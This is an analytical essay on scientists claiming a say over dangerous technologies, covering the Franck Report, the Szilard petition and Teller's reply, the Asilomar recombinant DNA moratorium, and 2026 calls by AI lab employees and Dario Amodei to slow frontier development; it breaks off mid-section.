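# Scientists deciding for humanity: the Manhattan Project petitions, the Asilomar conference and AI leaders

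## The bomb, recombinant DNA and the question of who may decide

Historians of science and political ethicists have long asked how much say scientists and engineers should have over the technologies they create. In the summer of 1945, some of the scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb tried to influence how the United States used it. In February 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the Californian coast, and agreed on conditions for experiments they wanted to do themselves. In 2026, leaders and employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies asked for help in slowing a technology their companies were developing. In each case, people who understood a danger, and had often helped to create it, claimed some part in deciding what should happen next, though they differed in their grounds and in the role they sought.

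### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret US government program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It originated in August 1939, when Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, told President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Energy Department's official history, writes that the Hungarian émigré physicist Leo Szilard helped to draft the letter, and that Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium in response. Research scientists dominated the effort until 1942, when the Army Corps of Engineers took over construction and procurement and the scientists moved into what Gosling calls a supporting role. General Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, commanded the project from September of that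 year. The vice president, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, set broad policy. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, and by the end of the war Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion.

The scientists worked at many sites. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago studied plutonium and designed reactors, and its staff achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on December 2, 1942. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico that opened in spring 1943 to design the bombs.

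Secrecy determined who could take part in any decision. General Groves's organization told workers only what they needed for their own jobs, censored the mail at Los Alamos and let nobody travel between sites without his permission, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Congressional leaders agreed to secret budgets without legislative oversight. Many employees learned what they had been making from radio news of Hiroshima. Even Harry Truman needed a briefing on the project after Roosevelt's death in April 1945 made him president. A scientist with doubts about the bomb therefore could not take them to a newspaper or congressman without breaking the rules. The official route to the president was through Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Interim Committee, an advisory group on atomic policy that had a panel of four scientists as its own advisers.

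### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that a laboratory has joined together from different sources, often from different species. The work begins with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. One of them, which a doctoral student in San Francisco isolated in 1972, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). A researcher can splice a piece of toad DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that replicates inside bacteria, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*. The bacterium then copies the foreign piece along with its own DNA. Yeast cells can also do the copying, according to *Recombinant DNA Technology*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, and the technique now supplies insulin and growth hormone for medical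 use.

The copying also worried biologists. *E. coli* commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) feared that new combinations of DNA, such as those containing genes from tumor viruses, might spread among people, animals or plants with unpredictable effects. They acknowledged that this was a judgment about potential risk, since few experiments had yet measured the hazard.

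These biologists worked in a very different setting from Groves's. They held posts in universities and research institutes on both sides of the Atlantic, and they published what they found. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research, funded the vast majority of the recombinant DNA projects, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. But the government relied largely on the judgment of fellow scientists when it awarded research money. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued its first rules for the field, regards the scientists' belief in their right to regulate themselves as the central theme of the controversy. A voluntary halt was possible because laboratories could generally decide for themselves whether to try a new combination of genes.

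### From 1939 to 2026

The recent episode concerns frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. On July 28, 2026, employees of several of these labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic, was one of the signers. He went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He published a second essay on November 30. *Anthropic CEO reveals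 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covered the essay and reported that Anthropic was delaying the training of a model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2, 1939 | Einstein writes to Roosevelt about uranium. |
| December 28, 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale production plants for the bomb. |
| June 1945 | Chicago scientists issue the Franck Report, which favors demonstrating the bomb before any attack on Japan. The Interim Committee recommends using it without warning. |
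| July 1945 | Szilard circulates a petition to the president among project scientists. The first test explosion takes place in New Mexico on July 16. |
| August 6 and 9, 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Hiroshima bomb kills 70,000 people at once and 140,000 by the end of the year, by the figures in Gosling. |
| July 26, 1974 | The journal *Science* prints the letter from Berg and colleagues, which asks scientists to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments. |
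| February 24–27, 1975 | About 150 molecular biologists meet at Asilomar and agree on terms for resuming the work. |
| July 1976 | The NIH issues guidelines for recombinant DNA research. |
| July 28, 2026 | Frontier lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier". |
| September and November 2026 | Amodei publishes his two essays on slowing AI development. |

### Knowledge, authority and legitimacy

A doctor may know better than anyone which treatment gives a patient the best chance, but still needs the patient's consent before starting it. The doctor has epistemic authority, which means being more likely than others to be right about a question, and this gives others a reason to believe what the doctor says. The patient has decision authority, the recognized right to settle the question, so the doctor has a reason to obey her decision. If she refuses, the doctor may argue with her but may not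 give the treatment.

A decision is legitimate when the person making it has the right to make it for those subject to it, whether or not it is wise. A patient who refuses a good operation may be choosing foolishly, but her choice is legitimate. If her doctor sedates her and operates anyway, he has done something he had no right to do, even if he was right about the medicine and she recovers. This is self-authorization, which means making a decision that binds or endangers others because one judges oneself fit to make it, without a mandate from them. A good outcome does not supply that mandate, although it may well affect how harshly people judge the doctor.

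Epistemic authority is also limited to particular subjects. A doctor knows the odds that a patient will survive an operation, but the patient knows better how much pain she would accept for another year of life. In 1945 a physicist could estimate the force of the explosion better than a diplomat could, but had no special insight into whether the sight of it would persuade the Japanese government to surrender, because that depended on Japanese politics. Whether ending the war sooner could justify destroying a city was a moral question, and it is doubtful that any profession has epistemic authority over moral questions.

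The medical example is simpler than the historical cases in one important way, because the doctor has a single patient and can ask her. Nobody can ask everyone who lives near a laboratory, let alone everyone whom a new weapon might kill. A president, a legislature or a public agency has to decide for them, and can have decision authority without legitimacy. Truman had the recognized power to order the use of the bomb, but the public in whose name he acted did not know that it existed, and the people of Hiroshima had no say. One can accept that the decision was his and still dispute its legitimacy.

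Self-authorization also happens inside the chain of command. In the autumn of 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the work in Chicago, was having the first experimental reactor built under the stands of a sports field in the middle of the city. Gosling writes that Compton had not told Groves or the executive committee that oversaw the research, although he sat on that committee himself. The discovery caused what Gosling calls a brief scare about a chain reaction running wild in a crowded city. Groves and a group of scientists that included Oppenheimer needed several days to satisfy themselves that the danger was small. The reactor ran safely, as Compton had been confident it would. He had a mandate to pursue a chain reaction, but it is hard to see who had given him the authority to accept even a small risk on behalf of Chicago's residents, who could not know about the experiment.

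### Warning, advising, restricting and deciding

Experts who see a danger in their field can warn, advise, restrict their own work, or decide for others. The authority they need depends on which of these they do.

Warning of a danger requires knowledge of it but does not change who decides what to do. Einstein told Roosevelt that he believed it was his duty to bring the facts to the president's attention. This duty to warn is the obligation of people who know of a danger to tell those who can act on it or will suffer from it. It includes being honest about uncertainty, as Einstein was. He thought a chain reaction was almost certain in the near future but a bomb was only conceivable, and he added that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

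Advice goes further, since it recommends a course of action and so draws on the adviser's view of what is worth pursuing. Einstein's letter also gave some advice, suggesting that Roosevelt appoint a trusted person to keep government departments informed, attend to the supply of uranium ore and find money for experiments. Roosevelt heeded the warning but chose his own arrangement, a committee of civilian and military representatives. The person advised keeps the authority to decide because they are free to take some of the advice and leave the rest.

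Scientists who restrict their own work may also be deciding for other people. A moratorium, which is an agreed temporary halt to a kind of work, exposes nobody to a new organism, but it can set back people who never agreed to it. Berg and colleagues accepted that their proposal would delay scientifically worthwhile experiments and might end some of them, so patients who stood to gain from the results might have to wait longer. Eleven American scientists signed the letter, and they addressed their request to researchers throughout the world, most of whom had no part in drafting it. The request was voluntary, though a young researcher might have found it difficult to refuse.

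Deciding for others means settling what risks they will run or what rules they must follow. It is easy to confuse with self-restriction, particularly when a moratorium ends. Scientists who resume a suspended experiment may think they are lifting a limit on their own conduct. But if the experiment is dangerous, they are also exposing technicians, cleaners and neighbors to it, and the precautions they choose determine how much risk those people bear.

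The cases differ in which of these things the experts did. The dissenting scientists of 1945 warned and advised. They could stop working, but they could not halt the project, because the Army controlled the plants and the bombs, and Stimson and the Army chief of staff issued the order to attack. The biologists had far more control. They warned of the hazard in 1973 and restricted their work in 1974. At Asilomar the next year, they agreed on terms for resuming it that affected the safety of people who were not there.

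AI leaders have warned the public and advised governments, and Anthropic's delay is a restriction on its own work. Whether they also decide for others depends on how one views the models they continue to build. Amodei (2026) holds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, as well as on the societies that govern it. If so, a company that chooses how carefully to train a model, or when to hold one back, also chooses how much risk people outside the company will face.

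## Special knowledge as a reason to speak: the Franck Report

The scientists who objected to the bombing of Japan could not prevent it, but they knew about a weapon that almost nobody else had heard of. In June 1945 seven members of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago gave that knowledge as their reason for advising the government on a matter outside their profession. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) opposed an unannounced attack on Japan and proposed that the United States first show the bomb to its allies in an uninhabited place.

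### How the report came about

By the spring of 1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its share of the work. Yoshida and von Hippel (2016), in *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power*, write that some of its staff then began to consider what nuclear weapons would mean for the future. Members of the laboratory had already produced a "Prospectus on Nucleonics" in November 1944, which Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, interprets as both expressing hope for international control of atomic weapons and setting out a plan for developing nuclear science at home.

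On June 1 Secretary of War Stimson's Interim Committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director and one of the committee's scientific advisers, believed scientists should have a large part in such decisions. He briefed his staff on the committee's findings on June 2, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. A group under James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics and a refugee from Germany, finished the Franck Report in response on June 11.

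The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. Rabinowitch wrote the text. He later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan, as Gene Dannen notes beside his transcription of the original.

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so Franck gave it to one of the secretary's assistants, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a letter criticizing the report but also urged Stimson to study it. Yoshida and von Hippel write that Stimson responded by asking his four scientific advisers for their view, while the museum is not certain that he ever saw the report. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) finds it unclear how far the Truman administration discussed it. Stimson's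 assistant George Harrison sent him a summary on June 26, but by then the Interim Committee had sided with the advisers, who saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that he lived behind "a kind of soundproof wall", from which one could write or travel to Washington and never get a reaction.

The public could not read the report until 1946, and then only in part. That January Rabinowitch asked for its release, to help a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. The Manhattan Project demanded eight changes. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares them with the original text. Some removed technical hints, such as mentions of thorium as a raw material. The censor also changed "a million times more destructive" than a rocket bomb to a thousand times. Wellerstein thinks this was probably because the larger figure suggested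 a hydrogen bomb.

Other cuts, which had no technical purpose, removed the view that the way the bomb first became known might be of fateful importance, and the closing plea to treat its use as a question of long-range national policy. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch had helped to found, printed the altered text on May 1, 1946. One sentence stayed hidden until 2014, when Wellerstein found an original on which someone had crossed it out in ink and typed over it with x's. It appears to read that early unannounced use "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany", and he is sure of every word except "nascent".

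### From knowledge to a duty to warn

The authors opened with a disclaimer. They "do not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy", they wrote. But events had made them "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware, and they therefore felt a duty to urge the government to recognize the political problems and prepare for the decisions ahead. Their reasoning can be set out in steps, the fourth of which they left unstated:

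1. We know of a danger.
2. The people it threatens do not know of it and cannot find out.
3. The danger is grave.
4. Those who know of a grave danger that others cannot discover should tell people who can act on it.
5. So we must speak.

The authors' knowledge was real but patchy, even in physics. They expected that in ten years a bomb with 20 kilograms of active material might explode at 6% efficiency, with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki two months later yielded about 21,000 tons, according to Burr (2005), *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Secrecy limited what people in Chicago could learn about the bombs' design. An edited text of the report, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), describes a yield of 20,000 tons as possible "at present" and corrects the area of the United States from six million square miles to three million.

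The Franck Report also cites the scientists' "prolonged preoccupation" with the political consequences of nuclear power as a qualification. Thinking about a question for a long time does not make anyone an expert on it, though few diplomats in 1945 had had the chance to think about this one at all. The scientists also had an interest in the answer, because they wanted any system of control to leave as much freedom for peaceful nuclear research as safety allowed. Eilbert warns that historians have relied heavily on the scientists' personal papers, which encourage readers to see acts of individual conscience and overlook the aims of a laboratory and a discipline. All this gave Stimson a reason to check the report's warning, though it did not make the warning false.

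The public certainly did not know, but senior officials knew a good deal. In September 1944 the science administrators Bush and Conant had written to Stimson about hydrogen bombs, the limits of secrecy, the danger of an arms race and the need for international inspection. Stimson, to whom the Chicago scientists addressed their warning, was therefore among those who needed it least. The report, of which there were six copies, carried a notice that showing it to anyone unauthorized would break the Espionage Act, so the warning could not reach the public, who needed it most.

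Kennette Benedict, who later headed the *Bulletin*, told the Nuclear Museum that the authors had felt a responsibility as citizens "to tell the world" how dangerous the weapon was. In June 1945 they told only the War Department, and their colleagues and successors reached the public after the war. That October, Rabinowitch and the physicist John Simpson argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral obligation to warn the public as well as policymakers.

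A claim that depends on other people's ignorance also weakens as they learn. Mian (2015), in *Out of the Nuclear Shadow*, argues that the world has now accepted what scientists struggled for decades to teach it about nuclear weapons, and that citizens must take over from the scientists. In 1945 the government could have ended much of the public's ignorance by lifting some of the secrecy, which would have weakened the Franck committee's claim to a special hearing.

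The danger is the easiest part of the argument to accept. The Franck Report warned of a surprise attack like the one on Pearl Harbor, magnified a thousandfold, in every major American city. With so much at stake, even an uncertain warning was worth giving. But the size of a danger does not determine who should decide how to meet it. A walker who finds that a flood has carried away a bridge should warn the drivers coming toward it, even if he is no engineer, but this does not give him the right to choose where they go instead.

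The Franck Report largely kept to this limit. It offered "some suggestions", asked the country's highest political and military leaders to weigh the use of the bomb, and left the details of international control to statesmen and lawyers. It went beyond warning when it recommended a demonstration. The scientists' knowledge of the danger could not show that a demonstration was the right response, so the recommendation had to rest on arguments that other people could judge for themselves.

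The preamble is less clear about what to do when a warning gets no answer. The scientists had arguably done their duty if Stimson had read the report and rejected it, but if an assistant had set it aside before he saw it, they had not yet warned the person who could act. From Chicago they could not tell which had happened, and their argument does not settle whether they would then have been justified in breaking the secrecy rules to reach someone else.

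The Franck Report also mentioned responsibility as a reason to speak. It said that the makers of this weapon could not disclaim responsibility for its use, as scientists once could for their discoveries. The petition Szilard circulated in July put more emphasis on moral responsibility.

### The case for a demonstration

The Franck Report began its policy argument with secrecy, which it argued could protect the United States for only a few years. British scientists already knew the basic facts, and French scientists could catch up quickly. Soviet physicists had understood the principles in 1940 and had enough experience to retrace the American work. Controlling the supply of uranium would not stop the Soviet Union either, since it covered a fifth of the earth's land and very likely had large reserves of its own.

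The Franck Report argued that a bigger arsenal would not make Americans safe either. A rival afraid of being outgunned might attack first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities beforehand, and much of the country's industry and population was crowded into a few metropolitan areas. Scientists had often found protection against new weapons, but the authors could not promise any against atomic bombs. The only alternative they saw to an international agreement was to scatter the major cities and their factories across the country, which they admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

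The Franck Report therefore called for an international agreement, backed by inspectors and controls on uranium. It argued that every great power had reason to want one and that only mistrust stood in the way. A surprise attack would make that mistrust worse, because other countries would hardly believe that a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it wanted to abolish it. The report proposed instead to explode a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. America could then offer to give up the weapon if other countries agreed to joint supervision.

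If no agreement was possible, the Franck Report argued, an early attack would be even less wise, because it would start an arms race that the United States had good reason to delay. Five or six more years of quiet work could give the country a substantial stockpile. Even a demonstration might then be a mistake, unless the public would pay for further development only after seeing one.

The Franck Report thus argued against a surprise attack whether one was hopeful or pessimistic about an agreement, which makes its case stronger than an appeal to trust alone. But it never estimated the losses from using the bomb or from withholding it. It accepted that using the bomb might save American lives and said only that the later losses "may" be greater. In his covering letter, Compton complained that the report had ignored the probable net saving of many lives. He added that if nobody used the bomb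 in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one.

The Franck Report proposed a demonstration to impress the allies and prepare the way for arms control, Yoshida and von Hippel point out, whereas Stimson's scientific advisers considered whether one would make Japan surrender. Many later discussions of the proposal mistake its audience. The physicist Ernest Lawrence had already suggested a demonstration for Japan on May 31, but officials rejected the idea because the bomb might fail and the Japanese might bring American prisoners to the site, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. The worry about prisoners would not have applied to a desert island, but a failure in front of the Soviet delegation would still have been awkward.

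Yoshida and von Hippel also work out what the Japanese government might have seen. A night explosion over the middle of Tokyo Bay need not have caused damage on land. But the fireball would have faded to about a tenth of its peak brightness within roughly eight seconds, few officials would have been watching, and the explosion would have left nothing to inspect the next day. A bomb over forested mountains within 50 kilometers of Tokyo would have left burned and fallen trees across an area three kilometers wide. They think the forest explosion could possibly have done as much to end the war as the destruction of two distant cities.

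### Whose consent the authors wanted

The Franck Report did not rule out dropping the bomb on Japan. It said that after a demonstration, the United States could use the bomb if the United Nations and public opinion at home approved, perhaps following an ultimatum to surrender or at least to evacuate a certain region. In June 1945 "United Nations" still meant mainly the wartime alliance, whose members signed the charter of the new organization two weeks after the report.

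This condition called for more consent than the president needed. A wartime agreement made at Quebec already required Britain's consent, though Burr notes that the Interim Committee recommended revoking that clause on June 21. The Franck Report also called for the approval of the other allies and the American public, who would have to know about the bomb before they could approve its use. A demonstration would therefore have not only preserved trust but also given other people the knowledge on which the scientists based their own claim to speak. The report did not call for Japanese consent, though an order to evacuate would have given the residents of a target some chance of escape.

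Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, regards the objections to a surprise attack as tactical rather than ethical and reads the conditions as advice on how to use the bomb without making the country an outcast. The Franck Report supports this reading where it presents allied approval as a way for other nations to "assume a share of the responsibility". Yet it also condemns the "wholesale destruction of civilian life", and its sentence about a nascent Germany suggests that the signatories cared what kind of country theirs would become, as well as how others would see it.

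Kirstein is more persuasive on how officials described the report. Compton told Harrison that the scientists wanted an international agreement to outlaw any use of the bomb in war, but he left out the conditions under which they would accept its use against Japan. Harrison then told Stimson that they rejected using it against any enemy country "at this time". This is fairly close to their position in June, but it also omits the conditions, so neither summary showed that the scientists would accept military use in some circumstances.

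### The forecasts

Later writers often praise the report for its foresight. *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (Kutchesfahani, 2020) notes that the predicted arms race followed and that nine states had nearly 14,000 nuclear weapons by 2020. The report's forecasts about public opinion were less accurate. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, cites a magazine survey in which more than three-quarters of Americans approved of the bombings.

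| Forecast in June 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Secrecy will protect the United States for only a few years. | The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. |
| Rivals may need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and eight or ten to draw even. | The first Soviet test took four years, but the American arsenal was still much larger in 1955. |
| Without effective international control, an arms race is certain. | Control efforts failed, and the race followed. |
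| The arms race is likely to lead to war. | No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. |
| The first bombs may be too weak to end Japanese resistance. | Japan surrendered on August 15, 1945. Historians dispute how far the bombs were responsible. |
| Once Americans understand the bomb, they will support every attempt to prevent its use. | Most Americans surveyed approved of its use against Japan. |

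The report's forecasts about secrecy and the Soviet bomb were good, though Bush and Conant had also foreseen that a monopoly would not last. Its most important claim, that a surprise attack would spoil the chance of an agreement, cannot be checked. No agreement followed the attack, but Yoshida and von Hippel doubt that a demonstration would have stopped the arms race either, given Stalin's paranoia. They also doubt that leaving the bomb unused would have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did.

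The survey is an imperfect test of the Franck Report's prediction, since people were judging an attack that had already happened. A poll taken before the attack, among people who knew what the bomb would do, might have gone differently. Still, the report said that one could be certain of public support for preventing the bomb's use, which was surprisingly confident for scientists who disclaimed authority on political questions.

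### What the authors did not know

An obvious objection is that the seven men knew little about the war. On June 18 President Truman and his military chiefs reviewed plans to invade the Japanese island of Kyushu on November 1 and heard a range of casualty estimates. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables, which in July revealed an attempt to obtain Soviet help in ending the war. The scientists in Chicago had access to none of this. The Franck Report did not discuss an invasion, although the likely casualties mattered greatly to any judgment about the bomb.

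They may also have misunderstood the plans for their own weapon. They wrote that fear of a German bomb was the compelling reason for building one so quickly. But *Always the target*, an article from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, quotes the Los Alamos historian David Hawkins as saying that the scientists did not know that officials had discussed Germany as a first target, and apparently rejected it, as early as May 1943.

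But the Franck Report was mainly about the years after the war, and knowing the strength of Japan's army did not help anyone predict them. The report asked leaders who had both the military and the scientific information to weigh the two together, a reasonable request from scientists who knew they had only part of it. Better information did not produce agreement among officials. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, proposed on June 27 that the United States give Japan a preliminary warning. Historians who can now read the invasion plans and the intercepted cables still disagree about whether the bombings were necessary.

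This reply does not cover everything in the report. The Franck Report doubted that the first bombs could break Japanese resistance, a military judgment that rested partly on the belief that those bombs would be small and inefficient. Stimson had good reason to give that judgment little weight, but much less reason to dismiss the warning about an arms race, which did not depend on it.

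## Having built the weapon as a reason for a say: the Szilard petition

By early July 1945 Leo Szilard no longer expected to talk the government out of dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities. When the Army suddenly forbade telephone calls from Chicago to Los Alamos, he gathered that a test was near and decided that the scientists should at least go on record against such an attack. Gest quotes this explanation from Szilard's recollections in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Gest worked as a young chemist at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, and signed a related petition.

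The Franck Report relied mainly on what its authors knew. In his petition, Szilard wrote on behalf of people who had worked on the weapon and objected to its use on moral grounds.

### What makers might owe

Someone who helps to create a danger may bear a responsibility for what becomes of it that an equally informed bystander does not. George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, knew more about the plans for the bomb than almost any scientist in Chicago, but he had not helped to build it. Many workers at Oak Ridge had helped to build it without knowing what it was. If knowledge gives people a reason to speak, Harrison had one and the workers did not, but if helping to build the bomb does, the workers had one once they learned what they had made.

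Makers can also stop working on the weapon, which bystanders cannot do. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944 after learning that Germany was not developing a bomb. Kirstein notes that Rotblat was threatened with arrest if he discussed his reasons, so he pretended he was leaving to rejoin his family in Europe.

This kind of responsibility still does not give someone the authority to decide. An engineer who finds a flaw in a car she designed has more reason to press for a recall than a motorist who reads about the flaw, but having designed the car does not entitle her to order the recall.

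### The two versions of the petition

Szilard began both versions by reminding Truman that the decision was his as commander in chief. He then explained why the signers were speaking. Until recently they had feared that an enemy might attack the United States with atomic bombs and that the only defense might be to strike back in kind, but that danger had passed.

This is as close as either text comes to an argument from having made the bomb. The signers had worked on a defense against Germany, and the government was about to use the result for something else. But the government had never agreed to use the bomb only against Germany. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes a 1944 agreement in which Roosevelt and Churchill considered using it against the Japanese. The signers' reason for joining the project did not bind the government, though it did give them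 grounds to reconsider their own part in the work.

On July 3, in the first version of *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". He called the bombs a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities". He pointed out that American aircraft were already attacking Japanese cities with methods that Americans had condemned when Germany used them on England. Fifty-nine people at the Chicago laboratory signed this version.

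Szilard then rewrote the text to attract more support. In the final version of July 17, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If Japan did refuse, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved before deciding.

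Kirstein finds the two versions strikingly similar, and neither did reject the bomb outright. Even in the body of the first, Szilard wrote that the country should not use the bomb, "at least not unless" Japan had heard the terms and had a chance to surrender. But the two versions would have committed Truman to different things. If Japan refused to surrender, he might have re-examined the ban he had already announced under the first version, whereas the ban in the second would have lapsed immediately.

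Szilard also cut the passages on ruthlessness, which held the most uncomfortable part of his moral case, because anyone who thought it wrong to destroy a city with one atomic bomb had to ask whether it was also wrong to destroy it with thousands of ordinary ones. He replaced them with two paragraphs about the years after the war. If rival powers had such weapons, he argued, every American city would be in danger of sudden annihilation, so America's lead carried an "obligation of restraint". Szilard kept the idea that those who make a weapon have special duties, but now applied it to the country.

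The final version of Szilard's petition had eleven more signatures than the first. He later recalled that the leading physicists and many biologists had signed the first version, but hardly any chemists. The chemists told him that the only question was whether using the bomb or continuing the war without it would save more lives. Judging by job titles, at least 19 signers of the final version were chemists, so the new wording probably persuaded some of them to sign, though it may also have lost him a few earlier supporters.

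The signers ranged from an assistant director of the laboratory to a technician and a woman whose job title was "computer". Few had contributed as much to the bomb as Szilard, who had helped draft the letter that alerted Roosevelt in 1939. If responsibility grows with contribution, he bore much more of it than most of the people whose signatures he wanted.

### The moral argument

Szilard made his fullest moral argument in a letter he sent with the first version of the petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) wrote that the president would probably decide on grounds of expediency, which a short petition could not deal with. Szilard wanted scientists to state their moral opposition however small their chance of influencing events.

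He reminded his colleagues that many of them blamed individual Germans for failing to protest against their country's crimes. Those Germans would have risked their lives or liberty, perhaps for nothing, and people blamed them anyway. The scientists risked only the displeasure of the officials in charge of their work. The argument can be put in steps:

1. People who stay silent about a wrong that their country commits share the guilt for it, even if a protest would have achieved nothing.
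2. Atomic attacks on Japan in the present phase of the war would be wrong.
3. We can protest at little risk.
4. The rest of the public cannot protest, because it does not know.
5. So we should protest.

None of these steps mentions having built the bomb. The comparison with Germany concerns citizens, most of whom had built nothing, and the fourth step is the Franck Report's argument from knowledge. Szilard described people who had worked on atomic power as "a sample of the population" who alone could form an opinion, though physicists and chemists from a few laboratories were far from representative. He could treat building the bomb and knowing about it as a single ground because, in a secret project, working on the bomb was almost the only way to learn of it.

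Having built the bomb strengthens the first step. A citizen can reply that the government acted without him, but that is harder for a physicist whose reactor research led to the bomb. Having built it doesn't strengthen the second step, because the chemists who refused to sign had also worked on the bomb, and they disagreed with Szilard about whether using it would be wrong.

### Teller's refusal

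Szilard hoped that Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian at Los Alamos, would collect signatures there. Teller received the form letter with the space for his name still blank, according to a note on Szilard (1945), *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*. He had already discussed the matter with Szilard, and he declined. The transcription in Teller (1945), *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, is dated July 4, but Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, dates the reply to July 2. If he is right, Teller was responding to their conversation and had not yet seen the argument about the Germans.

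Teller did not claim to be innocent. He wrote that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience" and that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. His case against signing runs roughly as follows:

1. It is an accident that we, rather than other people, worked out this weapon.
2. An accident of this kind does not give us a voice in how it is used.
3. That responsibility belongs in the end to the people as a whole.
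4. The people cannot exercise it until they know the facts.
5. So the one thing we are entitled to do is press for an end to the secrecy.

The first step is doubtful, since Teller had chosen the work and Szilard had helped start it. But the argument doesn't need the word "accident", because choosing to build something does not make a person a good judge of how others should use it. Teller accepted responsibility for his own work. He wrote that if Szilard convinced him the moral objections were valid, he should quit, but he hardly thought he should start protesting. Szilard believed that scientists who built the weapon and stayed silent shared the guilt for what others did with it.

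Teller's argument is stronger against scientists who claim a right to decide than against scientists who ask to be heard. The petitioners left the decision to Truman and asked him to consider their reasons, as any citizen who knew about the bomb might have done. Teller wanted "the people as a whole" to decide after the secrecy ended, which he expected to happen when the military situation allowed. By then the government would probably have used the bomb, leaving the public to decide only about later ones.

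Teller also gave his own opinion on how to use the bomb, and it was more drastic than Szilard's. He thought that nobody could outlaw one particular weapon and that the only hope was to get rid of war, for which people had to understand that the next one would be fatal. To teach them this, he wrote, "actual combat use might even be the best thing".

Teller later gave a different account of his refusal. He told an interviewer that Robert Oppenheimer had persuaded him not to circulate the petition by saying that scientists knew too little about politics to apply that kind of pressure. Teller said he was ashamed to have let Oppenheimer talk him out of "the right intention". The interview appears in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

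Little in the letter suggests that Teller had abandoned his own view. He sent Oppenheimer a copy with a note, which Wellerstein quotes, saying he believed the letter agreed with Oppenheimer's views "at least in the main points". Oppenheimer may have persuaded him, or they may have agreed from the start. Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin for evidence that the two men never differed on the matter.

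In his memoirs, more than fifty years after the letter, Teller concluded that Szilard had been right that the bomb's makers bore a special responsibility, and that Oppenheimer had been right that they knew too little about politics to have a valid opinion. He now thought the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and given Truman the plan. This answer is attractive because it would have used knowledge the scientists did have and left Truman with a wider choice. Wellerstein observes that the project put no technical effort into making a demonstration look like a realistic option.

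### Makers who disagreed

The physicist Eugene Wigner took Szilard's petition from Chicago to Oak Ridge, where people quickly signed it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History writes that military authorities then stopped it as a security risk, because it implied that the project had a usable bomb.

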